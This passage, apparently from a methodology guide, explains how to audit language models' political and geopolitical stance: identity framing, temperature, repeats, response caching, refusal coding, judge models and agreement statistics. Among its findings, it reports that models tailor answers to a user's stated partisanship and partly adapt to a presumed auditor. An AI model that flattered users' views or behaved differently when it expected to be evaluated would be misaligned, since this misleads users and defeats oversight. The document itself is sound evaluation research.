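All six models leaned left when the question had no introduction. When it began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share of answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models ended up right of centre. When the asker was a progressive Democrat, the answers hardly changed, shifting left by only an eighth as much as they had shifted right.

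The researchers also asked the models to guess who was asking when the prompt didn't say. The models named an auditor, a researcher or an academic. They said 75% of the time that this person wanted to hear the answer Democrats prefer, nearly as often as when the asker claimed to be a progressive. The researchers conclude that an ordinary audit partly measures how a model adapts its answers to a presumed auditor.

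The lopsided shift is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a model that already gives the Democratic answer to most questions has little room to move left and plenty of room to move right. The models furthest to the left also moved furthest to the right, but that would happen for any reason that brought all six to a similar conservative position. The models may instead have taken "as a conservative Republican" as a request for a conservative answer. The 75% figure is evidence against that being the whole explanation, since those prompts contained no such phrase. The experiment does clearly show that one sentence about the asker can reverse the direction of a measured lean.

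These questions were about American party politics, and stated nationality may have a larger or smaller effect on questions about rival countries. But the result suggests another explanation for the language effects. A question in Mandarin implies that the asker is Chinese, so a model might move towards China because of who seems to be asking rather than because of its Mandarin training data. Guey and colleagues' Portuguese test fits both explanations.

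An auditor can separate the effect of language from the effect of who is asking by posing each question in English and in Mandarin, once from someone who claims to live in Chicago and once from someone who claims to live in Shanghai. If the Mandarin shift is just as large when both askers claim to live in Chicago, the language itself is probably responsible. If the shift mostly disappears, the model is probably adapting to the person. This requires four versions of each prompt but no new questions.

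### System prompts and stated identities

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. The April 2026 experiment used no system prompt, and many audits that send questions to a model through a programming interface also omit it. The chatbots that people use generally have long system prompts. An audit without one is a reasonable test of the bare model, but an auditor who makes a claim about what a chatbot's users see should test the chatbot itself.

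A system prompt can also change how a model's answers affect one another. Armstrong tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the same model as Kang, and found that a first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely in 12% of pairs when the system prompt described a survey respondent, and in 81% when it described a helpful assistant. The large order effects that Kang found may therefore depend partly on the prompt.

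No prompt is completely neutral, because a model can still infer the asker's identity when the prompt omits it. But in a smaller test on the 30 most partisan questions, describing the asker as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American moved the average by less than 0.04. On the same measure, describing the asker as a conservative Republican moved it by 0.47. An auditor would therefore gain more from testing one strongly partisan identity on each side than from testing many everyday ones.

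A practical way to test a claim about a model's default stance is to ask every question without stating the user's identity, then repeat a random subset with three stated identities: a user from each of the two rival countries and one from a third. Suppose positive scores favour the United States, and a model averages +0.3 by default, +0.5 for American users and −0.4 for Chinese users. "Leans towards the United States" would be true of the default prompt but false for users who say they are Chinese, so the auditor should publish all three averages.

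## Setting the temperature and the number of repeats

Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always chose the first option on the Political Compass Test, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to +10. Repeating the test 10,000 times would give the same result every time, so it would not reveal the model's bias towards the first option.

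Repeats measure only the chance variation in a model's responses, which can be tiny. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action that reflect opposing cultural values. They repeated every scenario 30 or 50 times at temperature 0, and the typical model gave the same answer 99.5% of the time. Each model produced between 6,338 and 11,200 responses, but these typically held only as much information as about 227 independent ones. Treating 30 repeats as independent would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small.

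The choice of scenario mattered far more. Models took the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time when they were acting for a user, and 80% when they were judging someone else's behaviour. The researchers listed that option second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automated check could identify it, and they kept the order fixed. A preference for second options would therefore look like a cultural value, and 30 repeats would not separate the two. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but the surviving records don't give its size.

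### Sampling 300 configurations

Debevc and colleagues varied eight features of the prompt: its language, the introductory text, the instruction, whether the question or the options came first, the style of the option labels, the order of labels and options, and the length and wording of any political role the model had to play. These features can be combined in 134,400 ways. They used Latin hypercube sampling to choose 300 combinations for each model and role.

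This method builds a table with 300 rows and one column per feature. It lists each of the 14 languages about 21 times in one column, each of the four label styles about 75 times in another, and fills the remaining columns the same way. It then shuffles each column separately, and each row becomes one configuration. Like stratified sampling of questions, this avoids the uneven counts of a purely random draw. The 300 rows are enough to estimate the average effect of each feature, but too few to reveal every interaction, such as an instruction that matters only in Persian.

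For each configuration and proposition, the researchers read the probability that the model assigned to each option. These probabilities give the same average as infinitely many repeats would, so their main test needed no repeats.

Language was one of the most influential features, often shifting results by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. Relative to the scale, this is much smaller than the shift Guey and colleagues found with Mandarin on US–China disputes, though the two scales are not directly comparable. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could shift results as much as French or German did, so a shortage of training text doesn't obviously explain the effect.

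### What happens at a low temperature

Debevc and colleagues split the spread in a model's results into two parts:

total variance = response entropy + prompt sensitivity

They use "response entropy" for the average variance of answers within one configuration, which is what repeats measure. "Prompt sensitivity" is the variance between the averages of different configurations.

Suppose an auditor words a proposition about arms sales to Taiwan in two ways. At temperature 1, the model agrees (+1) with wording A 60% of the time and with wording B 40% of the time, and otherwise disagrees (−1). Lowering the temperature has this effect:

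| Temperature | Average, wording A | Average, wording B | Response entropy | Prompt sensitivity | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.5 | +0.38 | −0.38 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At temperature 0, an auditor who used only wording A would see agreement every time and might report a firm pro-American stance, while an auditor who used only wording B would report the opposite just as confidently. At temperature 1, repeating either wording would show that the model is close to evenly divided.

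In each of the four largest models in the study, total variance stayed roughly level as the temperature changed, but more of it came from the prompt at low temperatures. A model tested at a low temperature with a single wording therefore looks steadier than it is. The effect was much stronger in the Qwen models than in the Gemma models, possibly because Gemma's probabilities were already lopsided.

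Debevc and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1. The models' positions in different political roles were further apart at low temperatures, which favours a lower setting, but some of that extra distance probably comes from the same rounding of small preferences into firm answers.

The Political Compass Test mainly concerns domestic politics, so applying the temperature finding to geopolitics is an inference. The arithmetic applies to any question where a model's probability is split between options, but such splits may be more or less common on geopolitical questions. The small Qwen model that Kang tested usually gave one option a probability above 99%, and changing the temperature would hardly affect such answers.

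The closest geopolitical evidence comes from older models. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise the American side in a crisis with China over the Taiwan Strait. They scored how much the answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. For most of the models, rewording the prompt at temperature 0 could cause more inconsistency than repeating it at temperature 1. This agrees with Debevc and colleagues' finding, but because the score compares whole texts, it doesn't show whether the advice became more or less favourable to either country.

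Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues more generally against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model's probability of answering "true" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and chance adds 1/6, so the total for one response per question is 1/4. At temperature 0, every probability becomes 0 or 1, which removes the chance variance but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total is unchanged.

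The total variance is therefore the same as for a single response at temperature 1, but repeats can no longer reduce it. At temperature 1, two repeats cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average, for example from 2/3 to 3/4 if the probabilities were spread between 1/3 and 1.

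### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects how it groups the additions. When two words are almost equally likely, the difference in rounding can determine which one the model produces, and everything after that word may then differ too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies changes in batch size as the main reason that answers vary at temperature 0.

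The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the calculation, all 1,000 responses were identical.

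*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding has a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, so it is most likely to change an answer when the model is undecided. The 99.5% consistency in GYROval suggests that rounding rarely matters for short answers, but small differences can build up over a long task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran coding agents through the same tasks ten times. At temperature 0, one agent's success rate ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, and its results varied at least as much as at a higher temperature. An audit in which models search the web before answering might vary similarly.

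Auditors who run open models themselves can avoid this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that runs about 34% slower on average. The mode also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so another auditor can reproduce answers given at temperature 1. Commercial services have less reason to offer such a mode. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), making a whole batch of 11 requests deterministic because one required it cut the server's output by 56%.

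### When a cache fakes consistency

Repeats can also be identical because they are copies of a saved response. In a study of judge models, Anand sent requests through a gateway, a service that passes them on to the models. The gateway had saved earlier responses and was sending them again, so at first 99.8% of the repeats matched character for character. Measured chance variation was zero, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand found the fault because the log included an identifier for each response.

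At temperature 1, an auditor can check whether repeated answers are cached copies by asking for a paragraph of free text five times, since five identical paragraphs would almost certainly be copies. This check doesn't work for one-word answers at temperature 0, because genuine repeats are nearly all identical too. In that case, the auditor has to compare the response identifiers or turn off response caching in the service's settings. Adding a random string to each prompt would also bypass the cache, but it would change the wording. Prompt caching, which some services also offer, doesn't cause this problem because it saves the processed prompt rather than the answer.

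The log should also record the date, the exact prompt and the model version. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may change a model without changing its name, so responses collected a month apart may come from different models. Two names can also refer to the same model. In GYROval, Alice AI gave each answer as often as YandexGPT did on all 214 scenarios for which both had usable responses, so Didenko and colleagues count them as one model.

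### Choosing the settings

The temperature should match what users get. For a claim about a chatbot, that is the chatbot's normal setting. For a model that developers build into their own products, the default or recommended temperature is the natural choice. That temperature was 1 for all five models in the Taiwan Strait study. For Qwen 3 in conversation, Debevc and colleagues used 0.7 normally and 0.6 when the model reasoned before answering.

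Whether the model reasons before answering should match too. In matched runs, Qwen's reasoning mode typically reduced the spread of results across prompts by 44% on the social axis and moved the average economic position 0.33 points to the left. The two modes used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

If an auditor has to use a temperature of 0, for instance to match an earlier audit, they should use several wordings of each question. Didenko and colleagues tested 11 models at both temperature 0 and the developers' recommended temperatures, and the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. Temperature may therefore matter less for comparing models than for describing one model's position.

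A pilot with about five repeats of ten varied questions is enough for a rough estimate of how much chance matters. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, turns such an estimate into a number of repeats:

repeats = 4 × variance between repeats ÷ variance between questions

When the number of repeats per question is four times the variance between repeats divided by the variance between questions, four fifths of the variance in the questions' measured averages comes from real differences between the questions and one fifth from chance. The invented model from the first section has a variance of about 1 between repeats and 0.54 between questions, so it needs 4 × 1 ÷ 0.54 = 7.4 repeats, which rounds up to eight.

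Żatuchin developed the rule for auditing which brands models recommend, and is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of repeats, but Żatuchin withdrew that recommendation because it was based on synthetic data. In the corrected analysis, one or two repeats per question were enough for a set of 250 distinct questions, because answers varied so much from question to question. The data on five versions of a single question were too uncertain to support any particular number of repeats.

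The rule gives the number of repeats needed to tell questions apart, which suits a profile of a model's positions. An overall average needs fewer repeats. With the invented model's variances, asking seven questions four times each gives a standard error of 0.34 for the average over the wider universe of questions. Asking 28 questions once each also takes 28 responses but lowers the standard error to 0.23. Didenko and colleagues cite another analysis by Żatuchin, in which going from one repeat to 20 raised the generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

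Using several wordings of a question reduces the need for repeats. Two phrasings of each proposition, each with its reverse, give four responses per question, and averaging them also reduces chance error. One response to each prompt is then usually enough for an overall average. The auditor should still repeat some prompts, because otherwise they can't separate chance variation from sensitivity to wording.

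Debevc and colleagues read the model's probabilities instead of repeating the question. This works for one-word answers but not when a model reasons before answering, because its final probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to produce.

### When more repeats are worth it

Rare behaviour is the main exception. Suppose a model justifies an invasion in 2% of its answers to a particular question. At temperature 0 the auditor would probably never see this, and five repeats at temperature 1 would have a 10% chance of catching it. The auditor would need 149 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it. If 100 repeats produce no such answer, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

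A model that refuses a question 40% of the time at a higher temperature may never refuse it at temperature 0, because answering is more likely than refusing. Estimating the average refusal rate over many questions doesn't require many repeats of each, but measuring a 40% rate on one question to within ten percentage points takes about 90.

More repeats do not help when a failure is systematic. GYROval reports 38 cases in which a model gave no usable answer to a scenario in any of 30 repeats. Most unusable responses in the study were blank or unreadable rather than explicit refusals, so an auditor should check for technical faults before reporting that a model declined to answer.

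Repeats also matter more when the claim is about a single question or a comparison of two prompts, such as the same scenario with the countries swapped. In Żatuchin's simulations, even a large difference was detected only 15–19% of the time with five responses per prompt, and detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 responses per prompt.

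## Scoring the answers and measuring disagreement between coders

A coder scores free-text answers using a codebook, which defines each score and gives examples. For the Taiwan proposition, a codebook might assign +2 for unreserved support for a defence commitment, +1 for support with the caveat that the commitment could provoke Beijing, and 0 for presenting both arguments without taking a side.

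The way a codebook defines its scores can change a model's average even when the model's answers stay the same. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) scored answers about three policy issues and three conflicts on a five-point scale, with a separate label for refusals. An earlier codebook reserved the intermediate scores for answers about 90% on one side. Chalkidis lowered the figure to 75% so that judges would not record a distinct preference as neutral.

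Two people should separately code at least a sample of the answers, without seeing each other's scores or the model's name. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), reviewers first labelled 1,090 responses as refusals or not, and refined the definitions as they debated unclear cases. Two reviewers then independently labelled each of 390 new responses, and the whole group settled the few disagreements. Faulborn and colleagues used a simpler method, in which two of them coded 264 answers and discussed those they had scored differently. The auditor should calculate agreement before the coders discuss their scores, because the discussion resolves their disagreements.

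### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement, the share of answers that two coders score alike, can be high even when they disagree about nearly everything that matters. Suppose they sort 100 answers into refusals and replies:

| | Coder B: refusal | Coder B: reply |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: refusal | 2 | 5 |
| Coder A: reply | 5 | 88 |

They agree on 90 answers out of 100. But each coder labels 7% of the answers as refusals, and two people who assigned labels at random at that rate would agree 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

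kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The low figure is fair, because the coders agreed on only two of the 12 answers that at least one of them saw as a refusal.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. The Oversight Board used an automatic classifier to label all its responses, and the classifier matched the human decision on 380 of the 390 test responses. About half of the test responses were refusals, so 97.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.95. If only 2% had been refusals, the same error rates would give 97% agreement, but kappa would be 0.58 and most of the responses labeled as refusals would be ordinary replies.

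Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of coders, allows for missing scores and can take account of how far apart two scores are:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

On a stance scale, the auditor usually squares the distance between scores, so a disagreement between −2 and +2 counts 16 times as much as one between +1 and +2. The Oversight Board's reviewers, who worked in varying pairs from a pool of seven, reached an alpha of 0.964. Researchers often accept 0.67 as a minimum, although Krippendorff recommended 0.80 for anything beyond tentative conclusions. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), three language models coded the propositions of the Political Compass Test and disagreed on 5 of 120 codings. Their agreement with human coders was much less clear, with an alpha of 0.726 and a 90% interval that started at 0.66.

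The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers, and it has two versions:

consistency = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + leftover variance)

absolute agreement = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between coders + leftover variance)

Suppose one coder scores three answers −1, 0 and +1, and another scores them 0, +1 and +2. Consistency is 1, because both coders rank the answers in the same order with the same spacing. Absolute agreement is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.67, because the second coder always scores one point higher.

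Abboud and colleagues had a second judge model, GLM-4.7, rescore every pair of answers that Claude had scored for uneven treatment of two countries. GLM-4.7's averages were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's on the 15-point scale, so absolute agreement was 0.74. Consistency was higher, at 0.89, and the two judges ranked the seven models almost identically. Consistency is enough to show that one model leans further than another, because a constant difference between coders cancels out. Showing that a model leans towards the United States requires absolute agreement, since a coder who adds half a point to every answer can move an average across zero.

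### Refusals, rejected premises and balanced answers

In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an expert body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. Five of these enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive group and 14% about the permissive one.

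Adjusted for model, jurisdiction and target, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group (95% interval 2.8 to 27). The interval is wide despite thousands of responses, probably because each group had only five jurisdictions.

These rates depend on a broad definition of refusal. The reviewers counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal. On the Board's yes-or-no questions, such as whether to support a government, they also counted an answer as a refusal if it gave both sides equal weight without a yes or no. This definition suits a study of whether users get the criticism they ask for, but an auditor measuring stance would normally score the balanced answer 0, because the model has engaged with the question and taken a middle position.

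A clear yes or no can be ambiguous too. The Board coded "no, there are not good reasons to protest" as favourable to the government, and the models gave this answer more often about restrictive governments (232 answers) than permissive ones (145). But the reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the answers about restrictive governments, compared with 12% of those about permissive ones. Many of the "favourable" answers may have been warnings about the user's safety, so a codebook for stance should code such warnings separately from approval of the government.

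How a study scores partial answers can change its results considerably. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models openly refused requests about China more often than requests about other countries, by 18.4 percentage points. Also counting hedged answers that gave only part of the requested help widened the gap to 32.3 points. The effect of asking about collective action was similar under both definitions, at 26.9 and 29.9 points.

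Scoring refusals as 0 can even create an effect that the model's answers do not show. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how strongly answers shifted towards the user's stated identity. For Google's Gemma on climate change, the slope of this shift was 0.20 when the researchers left refusals out and 0.69 when they gave each refusal the midpoint score. Gemma mostly refused climate sceptics, so the midpoint scores made it appear to move towards them. A midpoint score is reasonable for a balanced answer, which arguably leaves the reader at the midpoint, but not for "I can't help with that".

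Leaving refusals out can instead make the remaining answers unrepresentative. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study of Swiss political questions, excluded four models from one test because they refused more than 25% of its questions. In another test, on referendums, Gemini refused 98% of questions in German with a brief prompt and 13% with full context, so which models pass such a threshold can depend on the prompt.

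Abboud and colleagues counted a refusal as unequal treatment only if the model refused for one country but not the other. Qwen3.5-122B's unevenness score was 4.96 overall, 3.56 on pairs without refusals and 3.27 on pairs without rejected premises. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest overall score, partly because it refused 21% of prompts and usually refused both versions. Excluding refusals leaves a different set of pairs for each model, so the resulting scores show how much refusals affect each model's score but can't be used to rank the models.

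Responses that reject a question's premise need their own label, because the event in the question may never have happened. They are also harder to recognize than refusals. Abboud and colleagues' text-matching rules and their judge agreed on about 96% of responses for both labels, but kappa was 0.86 for refusals and 0.71 for rejected premises.

The results of text matching need checking by hand. The rule in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) flags any response that contains phrases such as "I cannot" or has fewer than 50 characters, and the researchers checked most of the less certain matches by hand. In a stance audit, the same rule would wrongly flag the one-word answer "Agree" and the sentence "I cannot accept that Taiwan is a province of China", which states a firm position.

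A sensible default is to score balanced answers 0, score partial answers by the position they take, and treat refusals as missing. The auditor then reports the refusal rate for each side and tests how much the missing answers could change the average. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions and averages +0.5 on them. The average over all 100 would be +0.4 if every refusal counted as 0 and +0.8 if every refusal counted as +2. It would fall to 0 only if every refusal counted as −2, so the model's positive lean holds under any less extreme assumption.

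### Why one judge limits reliability

Most audits with thousands of free-text answers use a judge model, and every judge has its own way of reading each tested model. One judge may find DeepSeek's style more pro-Chinese than other judges do. Anand shows how this limits reliability by treating the tested model, not the individual answer, as the thing being measured. The score that a judge gives to a model's answer is then a sum:

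score = overall average + model + question + judge + model×question + model×judge + question×judge + model×question×judge + chance

Here model×judge is one judge's special generosity to one model. When two models answer the same questions for the same judges, the question, judge and question×judge terms are the same for both and cancel in the comparison. With n questions, k judges and r scorings of each answer by each judge, and V for the variance of a term, the remaining error is

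error variance = V(model×question) ÷ n + V(model×judge) ÷ k + V(model×question×judge) ÷ (n × k) + V(chance) ÷ (n × k × r)

and the generalizability coefficient is

coefficient = V(model) ÷ (V(model) + error variance)

The model×judge variance is the only part of the error that the auditor does not divide by the number of questions, because the judge brings the same generosity to every question. With one judge and an ever larger number of questions, the other three parts shrink to zero and leave

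limit = V(model) ÷ (V(model) + V(model×judge))

For example, let V(model) be 0.2, V(model×question) 0.6, V(model×judge) 0.1 and the last two variances 0.8 together, with each judge scoring each answer once:

| Questions | Coefficient, one judge | Coefficient, two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Two judges with 100 questions do better than one judge could with any number.

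Anand measured these variances on MT-Bench, a set of questions that tests chatbots' general ability. Under the benchmark's own scoring instructions, the limit for one judge was 0.798. To reach a coefficient of 0.75, an evaluator could use two judges and 30 questions or one judge and 77 questions. Reaching 0.78 took three judges and 30 questions or one judge and 209 questions. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of questions. The number of questions needed rises so steeply near the limit that exact figures there mean little. In a slightly different selection of the same data, the limit was 0.804, and one judge could reach 0.80 with 860 questions.

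The limit depends on the judges and their instructions. With a generic 0–5 scale and 30 questions, dropping three judges, including the deliberately weak one, cut the number of judges needed to reach 0.80 from 25 to 5. On matched data, replacing the generic scale with MT-Bench's own instructions, which include reference answers for some questions, cut that number from 18 to 3.

Side-by-side comparison nearly removed the limit, though that evidence comes from only 11 systems. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first, so the auditor has to show each pair in both orders. A stance audit can use this method by asking which of two answers is more favourable to China. The result ranks the models but does not show whether either one is favourable or unfavourable to China.

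The formula applies to comparisons between models. One judge is an even weaker basis for a claim about a single model's direction, because that claim requires absolute agreement. The next section covers ways to combine several judges.

Human coders also disagree. On a test of news summaries, Anand found that, relative to the real differences between the systems, experts disagreed roughly three to five times as much as judge models did about which systems were better. But consistent judges are not necessarily right. When Anand went from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles, the coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the correlation between the judges' ranking and the experts' rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

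### When the judge shares the lean

The formula counts only disagreement between judges, so it can't detect a lean they have in common.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) warn in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that even a very accurate judge can produce a false result if its errors follow the pattern under study. Suppose 100 answers from American models and 100 from Chinese models are all neutral and should score 0. A judge scores 190 of them (95%) correctly but gives −1 to the other ten, all from Chinese models. The Chinese models then average −0.10 and the American models 0, a gap due entirely to the judge's errors.

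Judges can also understate real leans. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), three open models coded tweets about abortion. Human coders had labelled 67.5% of the tweets as opposed, compared with 43.9% for Mistral and Qwen and 27.9% for Zephyr, mainly because the models labelled many opposed tweets as neutral. The researchers limit the finding to this set of tweets, but a judge that made the same error would make a strongly partisan model look moderate.

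A model acting as judge may also favour its own answers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared three candidate judges on how often they rated pairs of answers as even-handed. Command-A, from the Canadian company Cohere, rated its own pairs as even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did. The other two showed no clear bias of this kind. The simplest precaution is never to let a model score answers from its own developer's models.

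#### Judges from different countries

Chalkidis used DeepSeek V4 Pro (China), Mistral Large 3 (EU) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (US) as judges to score answers from GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3, and took the majority verdict. Alpha was 0.91 for template-based prompts and 0.82 for more realistic ones, where answers tended to be more hedged. DeepSeek differed most from the other two judges, and all three agreed least on Russia and Ukraine. An auditor who used only DeepSeek could therefore get a different result there. Publishing each judge's average alongside the combined score shows whether the conclusion depends on one judge.

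A panel of judges with different leanings can still share a bias. *PoliticsBench* used Grok, GPT and Claude models as judges because they had leaned right, left and towards the centre in its early tests. Kappa between them ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. But when they scored control answers written to be clearly left-wing, clearly right-wing and balanced, they did not place the balanced answer at the centre. An auditor can write similar controls for each issue, such as a pro-American, a pro-Chinese and a balanced answer on tariffs, and mix them in with the real answers.

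#### Hiding the country names

Abboud and colleagues replaced the countries' names with "Country X" and "Country Y" in 1,050 pairs of answers and had Claude score them again. Masking lowered the unevenness scores by an average of 0.25 points for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.05 for invented countries. The names therefore had little effect on the scores.

Hiding the names had more effect on which country the judge picked as coming off better. Among pairs of answers about the United States and China where Claude found a difference, it picked the United States in 79% with the names visible and 54% with them hidden. The clear American lean in the full results may therefore come partly from the judge. Other leans shrank less, with Ukraine's share falling from 82% to 72%. These figures come from only about 30 pairs for each conflict. Hiding the names also removes background knowledge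 that a coder can legitimately use, so the test can't show how much of the change is bias.

Masking has to cover more than country names. When the researchers hid only those names, GLM-4.7 still identified both countries in over 40% of pairs about real conflicts or tensions. Also replacing capitals, leaders and well-known places cut this to about 10%.

#### Checking against human coders

Human coders should score a subsample from scratch. Early in their work, Abboud and colleagues showed 20 people a judge's scores and asked whether they agreed. The participants accepted 80.6% of the scores, but the researchers thought this agreement was inflated, so they also had two new coders score 50 pairs without seeing any judge's scores.

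The agreement figures here are weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses. On 25 randomly chosen pairs, kappa was 0.81 between the two people and 0.69 between Claude and the people. On the 25 pairs where the two judge models disagreed most, it was still 0.67 between the two people but only 0.24 between Claude and the people. Claude was therefore a fairly good substitute for a human coder on typical answers but a poor one on difficult ones.

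Claude and the human coders also named the same favoured country in 96% of the pairs where both named one. But the human coders could see the country names too and may have shared Claude's assumptions, so this agreement does not settle the doubt raised by masking. An auditor can address this by giving some of the human coders masked answers and recruiting coders with different views of the dispute.

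Correlation with human scores is a weaker check. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score from three judges correlated 0.626 with the average score from three people on 100 answers from the condition where the judges agreed least. The correlation would be the same if a judge placed every answer a full point further to one side, so the auditor should also report the average difference between judge and human scores.

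That difference is easy to estimate. If the gaps between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, 100 answers to different questions estimate the average gap with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.14. To compare American and Chinese models, the auditor needs about 100 answers from each group, because a judge that is unbiased overall may still score one group too high and the other too low.

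## Using expert-survey methods to combine judgements

When several coders score the same answer differently, the auditor has to decide whether to record a single score and, if so, which one. Political scientists have faced the same problem for decades. They can't look up how left-wing a party is or how independent a country's judges are, so they ask a handful of specialists for ratings and combine them, a method they call an expert survey.

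### The Chapel Hill survey and V-Dem

The Chapel Hill Expert Survey places European parties on numerical scales, many of them from 0 to 10. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest wave, in which 609 political scientists, about 20 per country, placed the leaderships of 279 parties in 31 countries. The organisers left out Luxembourg because too few experts there completed the survey. Anyone can download the data and the codebook.

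The Chapel Hill Expert Survey team ran an extra survey in 2023 that comes close to a geopolitical stance audit. The *Ukraine Codebook* (2023) reports that 217 experts rated the positions of 274 parties in 30 countries on policies related to the war in Ukraine, which is only about seven experts per country.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, uses experts to rate countries. One of its questions asks how free a country is from political killings, on a five-point scale from 0 (systematic killings) to 4 (none). *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) gives a target of at least five experts for each question, country and year. For the latest edition, the project recruited an average of 5.1 for each country and topic. Normally at least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents of the country, and the project turns away people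 with close ties to parties or senior officials. Experts give a confidence level from 1 to 100 for each rating.

V-Dem keeps the experts' names secret because taking part could be dangerous in some countries. But it publishes their individual ratings and an estimate of each expert's reliability, as V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) explains, so other researchers can combine the ratings differently and see whether the result changes.

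### How many experts a rating needs

Expert surveys set their minimum number of respondents by rule of thumb. *Reliability and Validity of the 2002 and 2006 Chapel Hill Expert Surveys* (Hooghe, Bakker and colleagues, 2010) required at least four completed questionnaires per country, and only Estonia in 2002 fell short. V-Dem's *Cautionary Notes* for its 2024 release strongly advise against using a score based on three or fewer ratings. With so few ratings, a score can change noticeably when one expert leaves the project, even if nothing has changed in the country.

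A short calculation shows why four or five experts can be enough. In 2006, the standard deviation among Chapel Hill experts rating the same party on European integration averaged 0.14 of the scale's length, or 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose the parties' true positions have a standard deviation of 2.5. The variance is then 6.25 between parties and 1.96 between experts, so the generalizability coefficient for a single expert is 6.25 ÷ (6.25 + 1.96) = 0.76. Averaging over several experts divides the 1.96 by their number, which raises the coefficient to 0.93 with four experts, 0.96 with eight and 0.98 with 20. Most of the improvement comes from the first few experts. More experts are needed when the parties differ less from one another. If the standard deviation between parties were 1 instead of 2.5, four experts would give a coefficient of only 0.67.

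The coefficient comes from psychometrics, the statistics of psychological testing. *Evaluating Expert Judgements* (Steenbergen and Marks, 2007) also takes its methods for checking the quality of expert ratings from that field.

Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018), in *When Experts Disagree*, object to treating experts like respondents in an opinion poll. Pollsters sample people at random to learn what the population thinks, whereas researchers choose experts for their knowledge to learn about a party. Asking more experts gives a more certain estimate of average expert opinion, but that opinion may still be wrong. Ecker and colleagues (2021), in *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge*, compared experts' placements of parties with those of party politicians and with manifestos. They found that disagreement among the experts affected the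 gaps between these sources more than the number of experts did.

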